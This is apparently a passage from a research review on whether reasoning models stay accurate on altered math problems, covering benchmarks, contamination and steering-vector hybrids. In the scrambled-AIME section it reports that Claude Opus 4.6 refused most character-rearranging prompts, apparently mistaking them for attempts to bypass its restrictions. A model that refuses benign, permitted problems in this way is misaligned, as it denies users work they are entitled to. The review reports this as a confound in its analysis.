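The next table compares closely related standard and reasoning models. The rephrased problems come from Kirtane and colleagues, and the problems with new numbers come from Hong and colleagues.

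| Standard and reasoning model | Variants | Standard, original | Standard, variants | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini and its reasoning version | Rephrased | 26.8% | 28.7% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 and its reasoning version | Rephrased | 48.3% | 48.6% | 81.5% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | MATH, new numbers | 89.6% | 85.0% | 100% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | LeetCode, new numbers | 66.1% | 58.3% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
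| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH, new numbers | 90.4% | 80.0% | 91.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview | LeetCode, new numbers | 69.6% | 55.5% | 62.6% | 59.0% |

The reasoning model solved more of the variants in every row, but its accuracy drop was larger in three rows, the same in one and smaller in two. The reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi-4 solved about 30 points more of the rephrased problems than the standard version, although it looks less robust if only the drops are compared, since its accuracy fell by 3 points and the standard version's did not fall. The standard version's steady average is probably partly due to chance, because it combines a fall of 3.6 points on problems from MATH with a rise of 4.2 points on the others.

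Comparing Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B-Preview on MATH is fairer, because their original scores are less than a point apart. The reasoning model dropped 7.5 points and the standard model dropped 10.4. The two versions of Phi-4-mini also started level on GSM8K. With two added conditions, the standard version fell to 63.5% while the reasoning version scored 85.3%, so reasoning training helped with longer problems.

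Other evidence is less favourable. Switching reasoning on made almost no difference on Abdaljalil and colleagues' matched science problems. On Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, it often made models answer as if the puzzle were the familiar version.

Reasoning also gave no protection against typing errors in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and at a high setting, and its average accuracy on four tests was about 91% at both settings before they added errors. When they replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard in a tenth of the words, accuracy fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with it on. Adding fillers such as "um" hardly affected the smaller models they tested. Some typing errors may have changed the problem itself, because a mistyped digit gives a different quantity. Zhu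 and colleagues found that numbers played the largest part in failures on GSM8K.

### Competition problems in scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is a harsher test of how well models translate problems from an unfamiliar form. It applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions without changing the mathematics. Some replace words, for example by turning "least prime" into "most antiprime" and defining the new terms. Others reverse the letters of each word, mix the text with that of a second problem, or write it in a grid where alternate lines run backwards. Where needed, the prompt explains how to undo the transformation, so the models don't have to discover the rule.

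| Model | Average accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly refusals |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The two leading models from OpenAI and Google were largely unaffected, while the open models' average drops reached about 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused most prompts that involved rearranging characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook these prompts for attempts to bypass its restrictions. Its low score therefore reflects refusals and is weak evidence of how well it can solve the problems.

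All the models did fairly well when words were replaced, although these transformations are the most like a new cover story. The open models failed mainly when the text was reversed or laid out in a grid. When the text snaked across the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems and the Qwen3 model solved 16%. When it snaked up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. The mathematical structure is identical in both layouts, so the difference comes from reading the grid. A problem also counted as a failure if the model reached the 32,000-token limit, so some models may have run out of tokens before starting on the mathematics.

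This test doesn't isolate the effects of scale or reasoning training, because the open models it compares with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also reasoning models and differ from them in size, training and computing budget. The results show that reasoning training alone doesn't make a model resistant to changes in a problem's form.

### Single problems that expose a model

Even models with small average drops in accuracy can fail badly on particular variants. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, participants use a model's internal activity to predict whether it will still answer a problem correctly after the problem is rewritten. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) published nine examples in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* to show that their rewrites can mislead strong models. Four of them are below, each based on one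 problem.

| Model | Change | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Edits by an expert that keep the answer | 70% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrasing | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Different setting | 60% | 10% |

The experts who edited the problem for GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, used their knowledge of mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions. These are chosen examples, so they can't be compared with the averages in other studies. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests ten attempts at each version. If so, a standard significance test gives about a 7% probability of a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's by chance alone, and about 9% for GPT-5.2's. A search through many models, problems and edits would probably find some gaps of this size even if the edits had no effect.

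The challenge also generates variants from templates, and the published template contains a likely source of errors. Solvers must give a length as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and the sum m + n, but the program that calculates the answer tries only denominators below 1,000. A triangle with BC = 101, CA = 127 and AB = 40 meets the stated constraints, but the exact denominator of the length is 2,141,085, so the program's answer would be wrong. The organisers need to filter out such cases.

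In a first trial on one reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, a probe of the activations at the end of the question predicted with 58% accuracy whether answers would survive, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points. The second result would make sense if the model was unsure of many of the fragile answers from the start.

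GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer their developers' newest models. A brief search found no published test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon on original problems and matched variants. Developers could fill this gap by reporting scores on both in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

### More steps for translation

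One explanation for the gains from reasoning training is that a longer answer lets the model translate an unfamiliar problem into a familiar form before solving it. Token counts fit this explanation. OpenAI's o1-preview used far more tokens on rare ciphers than on common ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for disguised planning problems. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on scrambled AIME problems at its highest reasoning setting.

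Writing more isn't enough by itself, though. The 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems arranged around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them. Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 for written steps also helped only a little, reducing the average drop caused by damaged words from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Long reasoning may even create new difficulties. Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they received it alone. Part of their attention (the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it chooses the next one) still went to the previous problems. The study doesn't show that this caused the errors, and some answers reached the length limit. But if a model's own earlier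 work can interfere with what comes after, a long translation could make the solution that follows less reliable.

### Checking and restarting

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider a step, which researchers call backtracking. Backtracking could correct false recognition if a model chose a familiar method, noticed a condition that didn't fit, and started again.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ward, Lin and colleagues studied where backtracking comes from. They looked at the activations of a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no reasoning training, and found a pattern associated with backtracking. Adding this pattern to the activations of the related reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations did not. The base model therefore seems to contain a signal that affects backtracking only after reasoning training.

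This explains how a model might learn to reconsider, but not whether reconsidering helps with variants. In the altered rabbit puzzle, a reasoning model rejected the correct answer and returned to the answer to Fibonacci's original puzzle. Checking helps only if the model compares its method with the conditions as written, rather than with the version it memorized. To test whether backtracking corrects false recognition, one could suppress it while a model solves matched originals and structure-changing variants. If it does, accuracy should fall more on the variants than on the originals.

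### Learning when to use existing methods

A third explanation is that the base model already has the necessary methods, and that reasoning training teaches it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to rebuild a reasoning model's performance from its base model.

The researchers first sorted the activations for sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories of behaviour, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations. They then ran both models side by side and compared their predictions for each next token. When the models agreed, the program used that token. When they disagreed, the program used the reasoning model's activations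 to determine the category and added the matching vector to the base model's activations before the base model chose the token.

This combination, which the researchers call a hybrid, closed much of the gap for some models and little of it for others. The table shows results on 500 MATH problems for three reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
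|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across four model sizes and three sets of problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for models trained only by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, but their results for the four distilled models average 8.5%, or 11% with QwQ-32B included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use what it already knows, while imitation also teaches it new ways of reasoning. They had stated this conclusion more broadly in October 2025, before they separated the two kinds of training.

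Control experiments with two of the models support parts of this account. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two sets of problems. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20% to 28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the vectors changed only 5% to 12% of the tokens, so they can't simply have supplied the solutions.

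The hybrids did worse on harder problems than the 76% average suggests. For the reinforcement-learning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, they recovered about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only about half on the two sets of MATH problems, so the reconstruction misses a good part of what these larger models learned. The hybrid also gets help with more than when to reason, because the reasoning model marks every point where the base model is about to depart from it, and the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens.

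The contrast between the two kinds of training is also uncertain. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the reasoning models perform about equally well at comparable sizes, so the vectors must explain the difference in recovery. But at 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 59% on the 500 MATH problems, while the distilled one scored 93% and came from a different base model. The three models in the table are much more closely matched, and the contrast between them is still large. However, the researchers acknowledge that low recovery could mean their method failed to find suitable vectors.

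The main limitation for problem types is that the categories are general habits of reasoning. Knowing when to check a result is different from knowing when to use conservation of energy. Another limitation is that all the test problems were in their ordinary form. Running the hybrid on matched originals and variants would show whether its better timing carries over to unfamiliar surface features.

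### Contamination as a rival explanation

A reasoning model may also do better because it has seen more of the test problems. Reasoning training usually needs problems with answers that a computer can check, and published mathematics collections are a convenient source. If those collections included the original test problems, the drop in accuracy from originals to variants could become larger. If published variants or their templates entered the training data of later models, those models would look more robust without being better at recognizing problem types.

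DeepSeek-R1's results on RV-Bench fit the first possibility. It solved all 115 original MATH problems but only 92.5% of their 575 variants. For seven of the originals, however, it solved at most one of the five variants, and these seven account for at least 28 of its 43 errors. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the same on the variants and also had seven such problems. Memorisation could produce this pattern, but so could a few templates with wrong answer keys, numbers that make the arithmetic much harder or answers in an unexpected format. Checking whether the seven problems are the same for both models would help separate these causes.

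The rephrased problems of Kirtane and colleagues give less support to contamination as an explanation. Half of the original problems come from MATH, a widely used collection, and half from past competitions that MATH doesn't include. Averaged over the 34 models, scores dropped by about 1.5 points on the MATH half and 3.5 points on the other half. If the models had seen the MATH problems more often, contamination would suggest a larger drop on that half. But the models' high scores on the MATH half make a drop harder to detect, and the other problems were online too. The rewrites also keep the original answers, so a memorised answer would still be correct.

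Unpublished problems offer a cleaner test, because memorised originals couldn't explain a drop in accuracy on their variants. The AIMO organisers plan to draw half of their problems from material that has never appeared online. To measure the effect of reasoning training itself, researchers could train two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one copy's training data would include the test originals. They could then compare both copies with the base model on the originals and variants.
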